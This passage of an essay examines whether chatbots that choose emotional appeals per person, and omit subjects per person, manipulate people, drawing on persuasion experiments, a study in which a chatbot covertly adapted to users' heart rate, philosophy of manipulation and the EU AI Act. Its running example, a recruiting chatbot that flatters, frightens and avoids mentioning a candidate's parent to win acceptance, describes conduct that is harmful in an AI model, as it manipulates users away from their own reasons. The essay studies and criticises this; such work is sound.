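Emotional appeals that work less well than facts on average could still work better when chosen for each person. For example, an appeal to fear might raise willingness by 6 points in half of a recruiter's candidates and lower it by 4 in the other half, while an appeal to hope does the reverse. Each appeal would then have an average effect of only 1 point. A purely factual chatbot that raised everyone's willingness by 3 points would do better than one that used the same emotional appeal on everyone, but a chatbot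 that always chose the right appeal for each candidate would raise willingness by 6.

The reply shows that these experiments don't rule out a large effect, but it gives no reason to expect one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some models' only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. They could have used personal data to choose an emotion, but personalization added less than half a point on average. Perhaps they didn't try to choose one, since Poungpeth and colleagues found that models rely even more on logic when told to be persuasive. A chatbot may therefore need explicit instructions to choose among emotions.

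A direct test could compare three chatbots that have the same facts about a job. The first would stress the emotion that works best on average, the second would choose an emotion for each person at the start, and the third could change its choice after every reply. The difference between the first two would show what a profile adds, and the difference between the last two would show what adapting during the conversation adds. All three would have to make about the same number of factual claims, or the results might reflect how much information people received. The researchers would also have to record whether people accepted an offer that mattered to them, since the petition study suggests that the best way to change attitudes isn't always the best way to get people to act.

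Such a test would also need to examine what the chatbots leave out. A written message can omit Ben's mother, but in a conversation he can bring her up himself. The chatbot then has to discuss her, change the subject, or reply briefly and return to the shrinking team. Researchers could measure this by having some participants ask about the same omitted subject at a set point, then comparing how much each chatbot says about it and what the participants decide.

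## Do targets notice that an emotion was chosen for them?

Ana could notice four things about the recruiter's messages: that they appeal to her emotions, that someone tailored them to her, that they leave out a fitting emotion, and that they do so because of who she is. She could easily notice one of these without the others.

To make the omission personal, suppose that the chatbot now talks about family only with candidates whose families want them to go.

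| What Ana could notice | What she would need to know |
|---|---|
| The messages appeal to her emotions | How they make her feel, and that the recruiter intends it |
| Someone tailored them to her | What the recruiter knows about her, or what other candidates received |
| A fitting emotion is missing | What else matters to the decision |
| It is missing because of who she is | What is missing, and which candidates heard about it |

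Most of the evidence concerns tailoring. Participants in the petition experiments could report the emotions a message evoked when researchers asked, but someone can feel outraged without realizing that a chatbot is trying to outrage them. People can also see emotion where a designer intended none, as many seem to have done with the pessimistic, rational charity chatbot that Genç and colleagues tested.

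### Persuasion knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. In their model, buyers and sellers both pursue their own goals. Buyers have theories about how sellers try to influence them, and use these to judge the seller as well as the product and to decide how to respond. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, count both familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about marketers' goals in using them as persuasion knowledge.

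People who recognize a persuasion tactic have a chance to resist it, but they may not want to. Suppose a recruiting chatbot tells Ana for the third time that the company chose her over forty other candidates. At first she takes this as information about how good she is. Once she realizes that the chatbot is flattering her so that she'll sign, she takes it as information about the chatbot. She might then discount the praise, trust the chatbot less, or decide that every employer does this and carry on.

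Most adults know that salespeople use flattery and that burglar alarm advertisements use fear. But when a persuader avoids a subject, the text contains no tactic for them to recognize. Ana's persuasion knowledge should therefore help her more with the flattery than with the omission of the parent. This is a prediction from the model that experiments would have to confirm.

### Why a matched appeal might go unnoticed

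Regulatory fit theory predicts that a matched message feels right, which may keep people from noticing that it was matched to them. Something similar could happen when a message evokes an emotion the reader readily feels. For example, if Ana likes recognition, she has little reason to wonder why the chatbot keeps talking about it.

The feeling may also make people scrutinize a message less. *Incidental Experiences of Regulatory Fit and the Processing of Persuasive Appeals* (Koenig, Cesario and colleagues, 2009) reports three studies in which people who felt right for reasons unrelated to a message relied more on the expertise of its source. If Ana thinks the recruiter is an expert on careers abroad, she may check less of what the chatbot tells her.

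Regulatory fit makes people "feel right," and Cesario, Grant and Higgins (2004) tested what happens when people learn where that feeling comes from. Across four studies, fit made messages seem more persuasive and improved people's opinions of the topic. These effects disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the source of the feeling before people read the message. People had apparently mistaken the feeling for a sign that the message was right. When their thoughts about the message were negative, fit lowered their opinions of the topic, so feeling right seems to strengthen whatever judgment a person is already forming.

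Matching an emotion to a target could lose some of its benefit if the target notices. But people can most easily discount a feeling when its source is irrelevant, such as an earlier task. Ana's pride comes from the message itself and is based on a fact. If she learned that the recruiter had chosen pride because she likes recognition, she would have no obvious reason to stop feeling proud, though it would make sense for her to ask what else matters.

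Targets also never see what other people received. Fabio Carrella and colleagues point out in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that only the sender and the receiver know what a microtargeted political message says, so opponents can't challenge it. Ana can't tell from the praise she receives whether the chatbot praises every candidate or only those it expects to respond to praise.

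### When people resent tailoring

The American retailer Target once inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her pregnancy-related coupons before her family knew. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) mentions the case as an example of accurate targeting that caused a controversy. The coupons made Target's inference obvious. A recruiter's appeal to pride reveals much less about what the recruiter knows, so it may be harder to notice and resent.

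Kim and colleagues first asked which uses of personal information people accept. People objected less when a website used their activity on that site than when it used information from elsewhere. They also objected less when they had stated the information themselves than when a company had inferred it. The researchers compare this to friendship, where someone might willingly tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight, but mind if one heard it from the other or guessed it.

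The researchers then showed people the same advertisement with different explanations of why they were seeing it. According to The Intercept, in one experiment with 449 participants, those who read that the advertiser had tracked them across websites were about 24% less likely to be interested in buying or in visiting the advertiser. In another, people who read that the advertiser had inferred something about them were 17% less interested in buying than people who read that it had used information they provided, or who got no explanation.

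Disclosure can also help the advertiser. Kim and colleagues found that advertisements on a loyalty programme's website, which users trusted, did better when they disclosed a practice that people found acceptable. The blog post *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%* describes similar research by Christopher Summers and colleagues, in which people became more interested in buying when a caption said that an advertisement was targeted based on their online activity. The caption seemed to work only when the advertiser had actually targeted them and they thought it had judged them accurately.

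The recruiter's prediction that pride will move Ana is an inference, the kind of information people least like companies to use. If the chatbot told her it kept praising her because a model predicted she would respond to praise, she might well lose interest in the job. But a label told participants in these experiments about the targeting, so the results suggest how people might react once they notice it, not how often they would notice on their own.

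People may not notice that a political advertisement targets them even when it is labeled. *To see, or not to see?* (Jansen, 2024) reports four studies of labels that identify targeted political advertisements on social media. In the first, most participants didn't recall the label. In another, people who realized that an advertisement targeted them resisted it more and thought less of the politician. Awareness may not have caused the resistance, since people who distrust politicians may also be quicker to suspect targeting.

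*Balancing perceptions of targeting* (Jansen and Krämer, 2023) describes a 450-person experiment that compared Instagram's usual label with one modelled on its warnings about pandemic misinformation. Jansen and Krämer report that the new label helped people recognize the targeting. Recognizing it led them to see more benefits in it but didn't make them more concerned about privacy, so some people evidently like to receive messages that suit them.

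### A chatbot that read people's heart rates

A chatbot could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. For *Sensed but Not Told*, Xiaoyan Wei and colleagues had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations in a virtual reality headset. In each six-to-eight-minute conversation, a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot argued against an opinion the person held on a subject such as AI ethics or the cost of living. The headset had a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured pupil size, so people couldn't tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was using the sensors.

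Each participant had four conversations with the chatbot. In two of them, the chatbot received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it got neither the figures nor these instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more of each kind.

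Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the difference was 0.33 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement before and after discussing it with the chatbot. Across the whole session, they moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it used sensing than when it did not. They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). Wei and colleagues found no evidence that this advantage shrank after the disclosure. People may therefore have thought less of the chatbot's arguments once they knew about the sensing, while their opinions remained as easy to change.

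With only 24 participants, though, the study could have missed a considerable reduction. The 0.57-point estimate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07. Participants discussed different topics in their four conversations, so some of the variation may come from the topics.

The disclosure always came halfway through, because people can't go back to not knowing. The lower ratings afterwards could therefore have another cause, such as fatigue. But averaged over both versions of the chatbot, ratings rose from 2.84 in the first conversation to 3.24 in the second, then dropped to 1.96 in the third and stayed low, at 2.12, in the fourth. The disclosure explains such a sudden drop better than fatigue does. A fair test would randomly choose which participants learn about the sensing at the start.

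Based on these averages, ratings fell after the disclosure by about 1.5 points for the sensing chatbot and 0.5 points for the other one. Since participants believed that both were now reading their signals, suspicion alone should have lowered both ratings equally. The drops may have differed because the chatbot without sensing was already rated close to the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall. Another possible explanation is that people noticed something odd about the adapted replies, although at least one participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

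The researchers added the physiological data and the instructions to adapt at the same time, so even the large difference before the disclosure doesn't show that such data makes a chatbot more persuasive. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instructions alone, so the data did affect the replies. But another person's heart rate might have affected them just as much, and the researchers didn't test whether the chatbot correctly identified anyone's emotions.

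The sensing chatbot also argued more assertively. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the other version. If people were only responding to the assertive style, a recruiter could use it with every candidate without measuring heart rates. Researchers could separate the effect of assertiveness from the effect of using a person's own signals by giving the chatbot the same instructions with a stranger's signals.

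### Training and warnings

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a short exercise helps people spot advertisements that suit their personality. British women aged 18 to 40 saw ten beauty advertisements from the Facebook experiments by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. Five appealed to extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five to introverts. Participants said whether each advertisement targeted them.

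In the first experiment, with 284 women, one group answered a questionnaire about extraversion and saw how their scores compared with other people's. They then judged 90% of the advertisements correctly. A second group answered a questionnaire about technology instead and judged 64% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

A second experiment, with 544 women, tested which part of the exercise helped. Reading a description of extraversion made almost no difference (72% accuracy, compared with 70% for people who read about the unrelated trait). Answering the questionnaire without seeing a score raised accuracy to 83%. People therefore seem to need to think about their own personality, not just know which trait advertisers target.

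Participants had an easier task than Ana's, because they knew that some advertisements targeted their personality and were looking for those advertisements. They also only had to judge whether an advertisement suited them, which doesn't reveal whether anyone chose it for them. Suppose Ana sees 100 advertisements. Advertisers chose 20 of them for her because they suit her, and half of the other 80 suit her by coincidence. If she recognized every advertisement that suited her, she would pick out 60, but advertisers chose only a third of those for her.

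Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured whether people detected tailoring, but not whether it persuaded them. Carrella and colleagues measured persuasion instead, testing whether tailoring still worked when people were told about it. They ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, all of whom scored in the top or bottom 30% on openness. Each person rated 15 political advertisements, ten that matched their openness and five that didn't. A warning covered five of the matched advertisements until the person closed it. In the last two studies, the warning began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

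| Average persuasiveness rating (1 to 5) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matched, with warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Matched, no warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

Matched advertisements kept most of their advantage. In the researchers' statistical model, the warning removed about 12% of it in the first study, 22% in the second and 37% in the third. Only the last reduction reached statistical significance, and it did so narrowly.

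Carrella and colleagues regard all three reductions as negligible, because further tests showed that each was probably smaller than 0.126 points. That standard seems too loose, since the advantage was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning that lowered ratings by 0.12 points would have removed more than half of the advantage in any study and still counted as negligible. The studies give good evidence that warnings don't eliminate the advantage, but warnings may still reduce it.

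The tailoring may have seemed harmless because participants read in the instructions that their personality scores came from their own answers to earlier surveys on the same platform. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, people objected least to that kind of data use. A warning that someone had inferred their personality from their browsing might have put participants off more. Some may also have read the warning they saw as a recommendation, because it described the advertisement as suited to them.

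The result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Cesario, Grant and Higgins. Their participants stopped being influenced by a feeling once they knew its source, but these participants still found an advertisement more persuasive after learning why it might appeal to them. Perhaps they really liked the style or agreed with the argument, and learning that someone had expected this gave them no reason to change their minds. Matz and Teeny's team also found that telling people about the tailoring made no reliable difference, but the test was weak.

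### Noticing what is missing

None of these experiments tested whether people notice that a fitting emotion is missing, or whether they realize that a persuader left it out because of who they are. The experiments also did not compare how often people detect one-sided emphasis in a matched appeal and in an equally one-sided appeal that everyone receives. The claim that tailoring hides one-sidedness therefore rests on indirect evidence.

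A direct test would need three groups, with one hearing a matched pitch, one an equally one-sided generic pitch, and one a complete pitch that also mentions family. Researchers could first ask participants what a sensible person would consider before accepting. They could ask whether anything was missing from the pitch only after that, because the question would prompt participants to look for omissions. They could then ask what participants thought other candidates had heard.

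Researchers could use the group with the complete pitch to measure how often people report an omission that isn't there. If 40% of people who got a matched pitch said something important was missing, and 30% of people who got the complete pitch said the same, the omission itself would account for only 10 percentage points. Researchers would also have to check that people named the subject that was actually left out, since Ana might complain that the chatbot never mentioned taxes without thinking of her parent.

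Ana could adapt the exercise that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested by writing down, before she talks to the chatbot, what would make her hopeful, proud, afraid or sad about moving. She could then check the conversation against her list, which would probably include her parent. This wouldn't require her to detect any tailoring, and it would work just as well against a mass mailing. But it might fail for someone who has never thought about how a move would affect their family.

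In a conversation, people can also uncover an omission by objecting, as Ben would if he brought up his mother. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people objected less when they believed they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed questions such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others thought it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against everyone's initial view.

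People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to change its mind.

If the same is true of job offers, telling Ben that he's talking to a chatbot could make him less likely to bring up his mother. A label meant to put people on their guard could then make omissions harder to uncover. But Ben has much more at stake than people discussing when to exercise. He needs to know whether moving is a good idea, so he has a reason to object whether or not he wants to change the chatbot's mind.

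### Comparing what different people receive

An outside auditor, unlike Ana, can compare what the chatbot tells many people. Researchers already audit tailored text this way, as Islam did with climate messages for men and women. An auditor could pose as 20 candidates with the same work history, and write in ten of their profiles that the family favours the move and in the other ten that the family opposes it. None of the candidates would mention family in the chat, and the auditor would count how often the chatbot did.

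Suppose the chatbot mentioned family to eight of the candidates whose families favour the move and only two of those whose families oppose it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 2% of the time. But no single conversation would reveal the pattern. Ana couldn't tell why the chatbot hadn't mentioned family to her, because it would also have avoided the subject with two candidates whose families favour the move.

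Wei and colleagues recommend that systems record which bodily signals a chatbot received, when it received them, and which instructions to adapt were active. A similar record for the recruiter's chatbot would show that it had Ana's profile and instructions to use it, but not necessarily that it had avoided the subject of her parent. A language model can make such a choice without writing it down, so the auditor would still have to compare conversations.

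Wei and colleagues also want users to be able to turn off the sensing, which should remove both the data and the instructions for using it. If Ana could turn off the use of her profile, she could ask the chatbot the same questions in both modes and might find that it praised her much less without the profile. But a couple of conversations can differ by chance, and the chatbot might have learned what she cares about from her questions even with the profile off.

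Comparing messages also can't reveal what the chatbot leaves out for everyone. In the original example, it never mentions a parent to either Ana or Ben. If they compared their messages, they would discover that the chatbot had flattered her and frightened him, but nothing in the messages would show them the omission. An auditor could find it only with an independent list of what matters in such a decision, perhaps drawn from people who had moved abroad and people who had decided to stay.

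## Is it manipulation if every emotion evoked is fitting?

An auditor who knew everything the chatbot does still couldn't tell from that alone whether it manipulates Ana and Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics includes focusing a person's attention on something she fears about an option and heightening that fear until she changes her mind. The recruiter does much the same to Ben, who fears what will happen to his team if he stays. But philosophers disagree about what, if anything, the tactics on the list have in common.

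The simplest objections don't apply to the job-abroad example. The chatbot tells no lies, and Ana's pride and Ben's fear both fit the facts. The chatbot also doesn't threaten or nag either of them, so theories that treat manipulation as a kind of pressure give little reason to object.

### Can attention be faulty?

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should be appropriate to the situation. The recruiter doesn't seem to violate these two ideals. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle also included an ideal for attention, which people fall short of when they focus too much on something less relevant to their choice.

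On this account, the recruiter can manipulate Ana by evoking fitting pride, because the company's preference for her matters little to whether she should move. If she had been the only applicant, the work would be the same and her parent would be just as far away. An emotion can therefore fit its object and still be nearly irrelevant to the decision. If most of the messages are about why the company wanted her, the recruiter is trying to make her dwell on a minor consideration.

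Ben's case is less clear, because the shrinking team is a good reason to consider leaving. The objection has to be that his mother matters at least as much and the chatbot never mentions her. This assumes that people should give things attention roughly in proportion to how much they matter, and that we should judge the recruiter's messages without considering what else Ben hears or thinks about. The recruiter could reply that if Ben phones his mother every evening and avoids thinking about work, messages about the team might make his attention more balanced.

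The verdict also depends on which standard of relevance is used. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own standard, while Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective one. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept of manipulation.

Suppose two recruiters send Ana identical messages. One believes that adults shouldn't let their parents hold them back. The other thinks that Ana's parent should be her main concern, and avoids the subject so that she won't think about it. If we judge each recruiter by their own view of what should matter to Ana, only the second is manipulating her. This test captures a real difference between them, but it also excuses anyone with convenient beliefs. It is also hard to apply to software that ranks appeals by predicted effect, since the software may have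 no view about what should matter to Ana.

An objective standard treats both recruiters alike, but someone has to work out what is relevant to Ana's decision. Her own considered view seems the best guide, since a parent matters more to some people than to others.

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter condition for persuasion in a democracy, one that excludes appeals to emotions the persuader doesn't share. The recruiter isn't afraid for Ben's team and may be pleased that it's shrinking. But outside politics, this rule would forbid too much. A doctor can warn a patient about high blood pressure without being frightened of it.

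Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the move is good for Ana because the work is better, but she accepts because she enjoys feeling wanted. On Renzo's account, the recruiter may have manipulated her even though she made the right decision. The recruiter could answer that recognition is one of Ana's own reasons for choosing a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories of this type have to specify which reasons count.

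### Influence that the target can't see

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They allow that someone can be manipulated and still decide rationally, so showing that Ben's fear is fitting wouldn't clear the recruiter of manipulation.

Susser and colleagues give an example that is close to personalized selection. You plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you're likely to see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues conclude that your friends manipulated you, even though they appealed to a worry you already had and you made what you consider the better decision.

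Ben knows more than you do in that example, because he knows that the messages come from a recruiter who wants him to take the job. But he doesn't know that the chatbot talks about his team because a model predicted that fear would persuade him. So the argument against the recruiter works only if hiding how an appeal was chosen is enough to make it manipulative, even when the attempt to persuade is obvious.

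The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related difficulty about what a persuader has to reveal for an influence not to be hidden. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it explain the psychology behind them? Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on reasonable assumptions, and smokers understand roughly why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoking, the influence would be hidden because it would exploit a false assumption.

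Ben probably assumes that a recruiter will talk up the job, but he may not realize that its chatbot has estimated his weaknesses. Susser and colleagues judge Cambridge Analytica similarly, partly because viewers were unlikely to know that the company had tailored its advertisements to them. An awkward consequence is that the practice could stop being manipulative just by becoming common. If everyone expected recruiters to choose emotional appeals this way, the chatbot would no longer be exploiting a false assumption, even though its messages would be the same.

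The role of vulnerability is also unsettled. In *Online Manipulation*, hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition, and exploiting vulnerabilities is how manipulators usually exert hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) make targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities part of their definition of online manipulation in a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They take individual vulnerabilities to include those that come from personality or circumstances, so Ana's liking for recognition might qualify.

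The recruiter could object that this makes every effective appeal count as exploiting a weakness. If Ben responds to fear because he takes real dangers seriously, that is arguably a strength. The objection is stronger against the companion paper's definition than against the view that hiddenness alone is enough for manipulation.

Susser and colleagues think personalization makes manipulation worse but isn't necessary for it, since a mass mailing can also be manipulative if its influence is hidden. They worry more about targeted influence because they expect it to be more effective. The experiments give that expectation limited support, because tailoring often adds little to a good generic message.

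### Why the persuader chose that emotion

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire is an expert in online marketing who has never planned to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk thinks the advertisers have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues would presumably say that she has merely been moved by bad reasons, which is how they treat guilt trips and other open appeals.

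Klenk also describes a car seller who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think if they saw him in a more expensive model. If manipulation has to be hidden, the seller stops being a manipulator once the buyer recognizes the tactic. Klenk finds this implausible, because whether someone acts manipulatively shouldn't depend on how alert the other person is. Requiring manipulation to be hidden could also suggest that victims are partly to blame for not noticing it.

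This objection works against the claim that a particular person has been manipulated, because Susser and colleagues count someone as manipulated only if the influence succeeds. But they also propose judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The seller's tactic could still be a manipulative practice even if a particular buyer sees through it, and so could the recruiter's even if Ana recognizes the flattery.

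Klenk's own definition concerns the manipulator's reasons. A persuader acts manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the chosen method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Klenk originally called this careless influence but now calls it the indifference view. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested manipulators are lazy, when many scheme with great care.

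The recruiter is careful about what works on Ana, but may be indifferent to her reasons. Suppose its system makes these estimates:

| Emotion | Effect on Ana's willingness to accept | How much its subject matters to her |
|---|---|---|
| Pride at being chosen | +8 | A little |
| Hope for better work | +6 | A lot |
| Fear about her present team | +2 | Somewhat |
| Sadness about her parent | −7 | A lot |

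A system that chooses appeals by their effect stresses pride and avoids sadness, while one that chooses by relevance talks about the work and the parent. With a candidate who cared most about recognition, both systems might stress pride, and an observer couldn't tell them apart from that conversation. They would still differ on Klenk's account, because only the second system chose pride for its relevance to the decision.

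To apply his test, we can ask whether the recruiter would have used the same method even if it revealed none of Ana's reasons. The answer is yes if the system would have praised her just as readily for achievements unrelated to the job. In that case, her pride is fitting only as a side effect.

A more scrupulous recruiter might limit the system to appeals that evoke a fitting emotion and state a real reason to take the job, and have it send the most effective of these. The system would drop the fear message if Ben's team stopped shrinking, so this recruiter isn't wholly indifferent to his reasons. But the limit explains only why the system could use fear. It chose fear over hope because fear works better on Ben. Whether truthful personalized selection is manipulative depends on whether we ask why an appeal was allowed or why it was chosen, and Klenk's definition doesn't clearly settle which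 we should ask.

Even if the recruiter manipulated Ana, it wouldn't follow that the recruiter acted wrongly. Klenk doesn't treat "manipulative" as a term of blame. He thinks parents often permissibly manipulate young children, for instance by using whatever gets them to do something when they can't yet grasp the reasons for it. He also accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative on his account. Condemning the recruiter therefore requires another premise, such as that Ana is an adult who can weigh her own reasons and is entitled to do so.

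### Doctors, teachers and friends

People constantly choose what to stress for each listener. A doctor might warn one smoker about lung disease and tell another how much easier it will be to play with his grandchildren if he quits. A teacher might encourage a nervous student and challenge a complacent one. The recruiter can argue that if these people aren't manipulating anyone, its chatbot isn't either.

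One version of this defence is that nobody can speak without stressing something, but that doesn't justify every way of choosing what to stress. A surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, so choosing the order deliberately seems harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door.

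A better defence is that a tailored message may make someone notice something important when a standard one fails to engage them. If Ben throws away the company's cheerful brochure, he may never think about what will happen when his team shrinks. A message that frightens him could help him decide well. On Klenk's account, it needn't be manipulative, provided the recruiter chose it because it would help Ben see that reason.

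The comparison with friends helps the recruiter less when we consider the parent the system never mentions. A friend who realized that Ana hadn't thought about her parent would normally bring the subject up, even if he hoped she would take the job. The recruiter's system avoids it because raising it would make her less likely to accept. The friend also tries to work out what would be good for Ana, while the system's goal from the start is to get her to accept.

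People with good intentions can still manipulate. A doctor who simply picks whatever frightens a patient into giving up smoking may be as indifferent to the patient's reasons as the recruiter is, and that would also be manipulative on Klenk's account. The doctor might have a better justification than the recruiter, because the patient's health is at stake and the doctor has a duty to protect it. For Susser and colleagues, even a kind friend can manipulate, as the articles about alcohol show. They could distinguish ordinary tact from manipulation on the grounds that we expect our friends to choose their words with us in mind.

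Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well when someone nudges them (steers their choice without forbidding any option). But the designer of a nudge can rely on that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends, and a persuader can do the same with fitting emotions. Ben may reason well from a real danger to the conclusion that he should leave, but the recruiter raised that danger because it expected him to reason that way.

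### Changing the offer or changing the persuasion

Kaptein and Eckles (2010), in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, distinguish systems that adapt what they offer from systems that adapt how they persuade. A music service that learns your taste adapts which songs it recommends to you. A system with a persuasion profile can promote the same thing to everyone and vary only how it persuades each person.

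A job site that showed Ana research jobs and showed Ben jobs near his mother would be adapting the offer. The recruiter has one job to fill and adapts only the persuasion. A recommender system can be defended on the grounds that it uses personal data to find people what they want, but the recruiter can't, because it uses its data about Ana to persuade her to take the job it has to fill.

Kaptein and Eckles also point out that a persuasion profile learned for one purpose can be used for unrelated ones. An insurance company would have little use for Ben's job preferences, but it could use the fact that fear persuades him. He might reveal this to a recruiter while discussing a real danger and later face fear appeals from companies that filter their appeals much less scrupulously. Truthful personalized selection can therefore create a risk outside the original conversation.

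The distinction doesn't show that adapting the persuasion is wrong. The doctor also wants every smoker to quit and changes only her argument. She differs from the recruiter in whether the listener shares the goal, or would on reflection. Many smokers already want to quit, but Ana is still deciding whether she wants the job.

### Is it worse to leave something out?

Choosing what to suppress for each person seems harder to defend than choosing what to stress. When the system stresses an emotion, the most effective appeal may also concern something important to the target. In the table, hope is both effective and relevant, and a small change in the estimates would make it the system's first choice. But the system suppresses a subject because it would lead Ana to decline, and a subject that matters a lot to her is especially likely to do that. The system is therefore more likely to avoid mentioning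 her parent if her parent is a strong reason for her not to move.

The system uses Ana's reasons to decide what to keep from her, which goes beyond indifference. On Renzo's account, this looks like a clear case of interfering with her efforts to respond to those reasons.

The recruiter can reply that Ana already knows she has a parent. Employers have no general duty to argue against their own offers, and she doesn't expect them to. This is a reasonable defence of never mentioning family to anyone. It is weaker if the chatbot raises the subject only with candidates whose families want them to go. A candidate who had heard that the chatbot discusses family might take its silence to mean that her situation raised no concerns.

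Silence can also be kind. If Ana's parent had recently died, a considerate recruiter might avoid the subject to spare her pain, and would do so even if mentioning it made her more likely to accept. The recruiter in the example would bring it up in that case. A chatbot that changes the topic whenever Ben mentions his mother goes further than one that doesn't bring her up, because it interferes with his own effort to think about her.

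Choosing what to leave out for each person isn't worse in every respect than leaving out the same things for everyone. A recruiter's mass mailing that never mentions family affects every candidate who needed to think about it, while a personalized system would discuss family with some candidates. But it would do so only with those for whom family supports the recruiter's case.

### Would disclosure or consent help?

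On Susser and colleagues' account, disclosure can change whether an influence counts as manipulation. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them and how, they can take that into account like any other fact. A label such as "these messages are personalized" wouldn't be enough, because Ana might assume it means that the chatbot personalizes the job information she sees. To correct that assumption, the recruiter would have to tell her that the chatbot chooses which emotions to evoke by how strongly they move her, and that it avoids subjects that might put her off.

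For Klenk, the influence would still be manipulative after disclosure, because disclosure wouldn't change why the recruiter chose pride. Disclosure could make the manipulation less harmful by helping Ana resist it. But De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can find a nudge easy to resist even if it isn't transparent. Ana might turn down the job because of her parent without suspecting that the recruiter had avoided the subject. Knowing about an influence also may not be enough to resist it, since Zaire knew about the targeting and still couldn't resist its effect.

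The recruiter's reluctance to disclose its method may be evidence about whether the method is manipulative. According to Kaptein and Eckles, systems that adapt their persuasion to individuals generally do worse when they reveal it. The experiments with warnings found mixed effects, so we can't assume that disclosure would reduce acceptances by much. Still, if the recruiter expects Ana to object to the method, it has a reason to ask whether her objection would be justified.

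Consent makes more of a difference when the target chooses the goal. Someone who wants to stop smoking might tell an app to use whatever emotion keeps her away from cigarettes. The app would then be selecting emotions for her own purpose, and she could change her mind. If Ana ticked a consent box on a job application, she would instead be letting somebody else influence a decision she hasn't made yet, and perhaps she would agree only because she couldn't apply otherwise. The recruiter also couldn't use flattery to get her agreement, since many medical ethicists hold that manipulation makes consent invalid.

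Omissions are also hard to consent to. To give informed consent to the recruiter's silence about her parent, Ana would have to know that it would avoid the subject, and being told would make her think about it. She could sensibly agree to a general rule, such as not discussing her family's health with a company. But she can't knowingly agree to forget something she would otherwise have considered.

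### Where European law draws the line

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

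The article lists manipulative techniques separately from deceptive ones, so telling the truth doesn't by itself exempt the recruiter. Choosing which emotion to evoke in Ana by its predicted effect and hiding her strongest reason to refuse might count as a manipulative technique. It's less clear that this appreciably impairs her ability to decide, since she knows about her parent and can ask questions. The ban also requires significant harm, which is harder to show. If the job is as good as the recruiter claims, the ban probably doesn't apply, however the recruiter chose its appeals. The case would be stronger if Ana gave up a secure position and the recruiter had good reason to expect that the move would ruin her.

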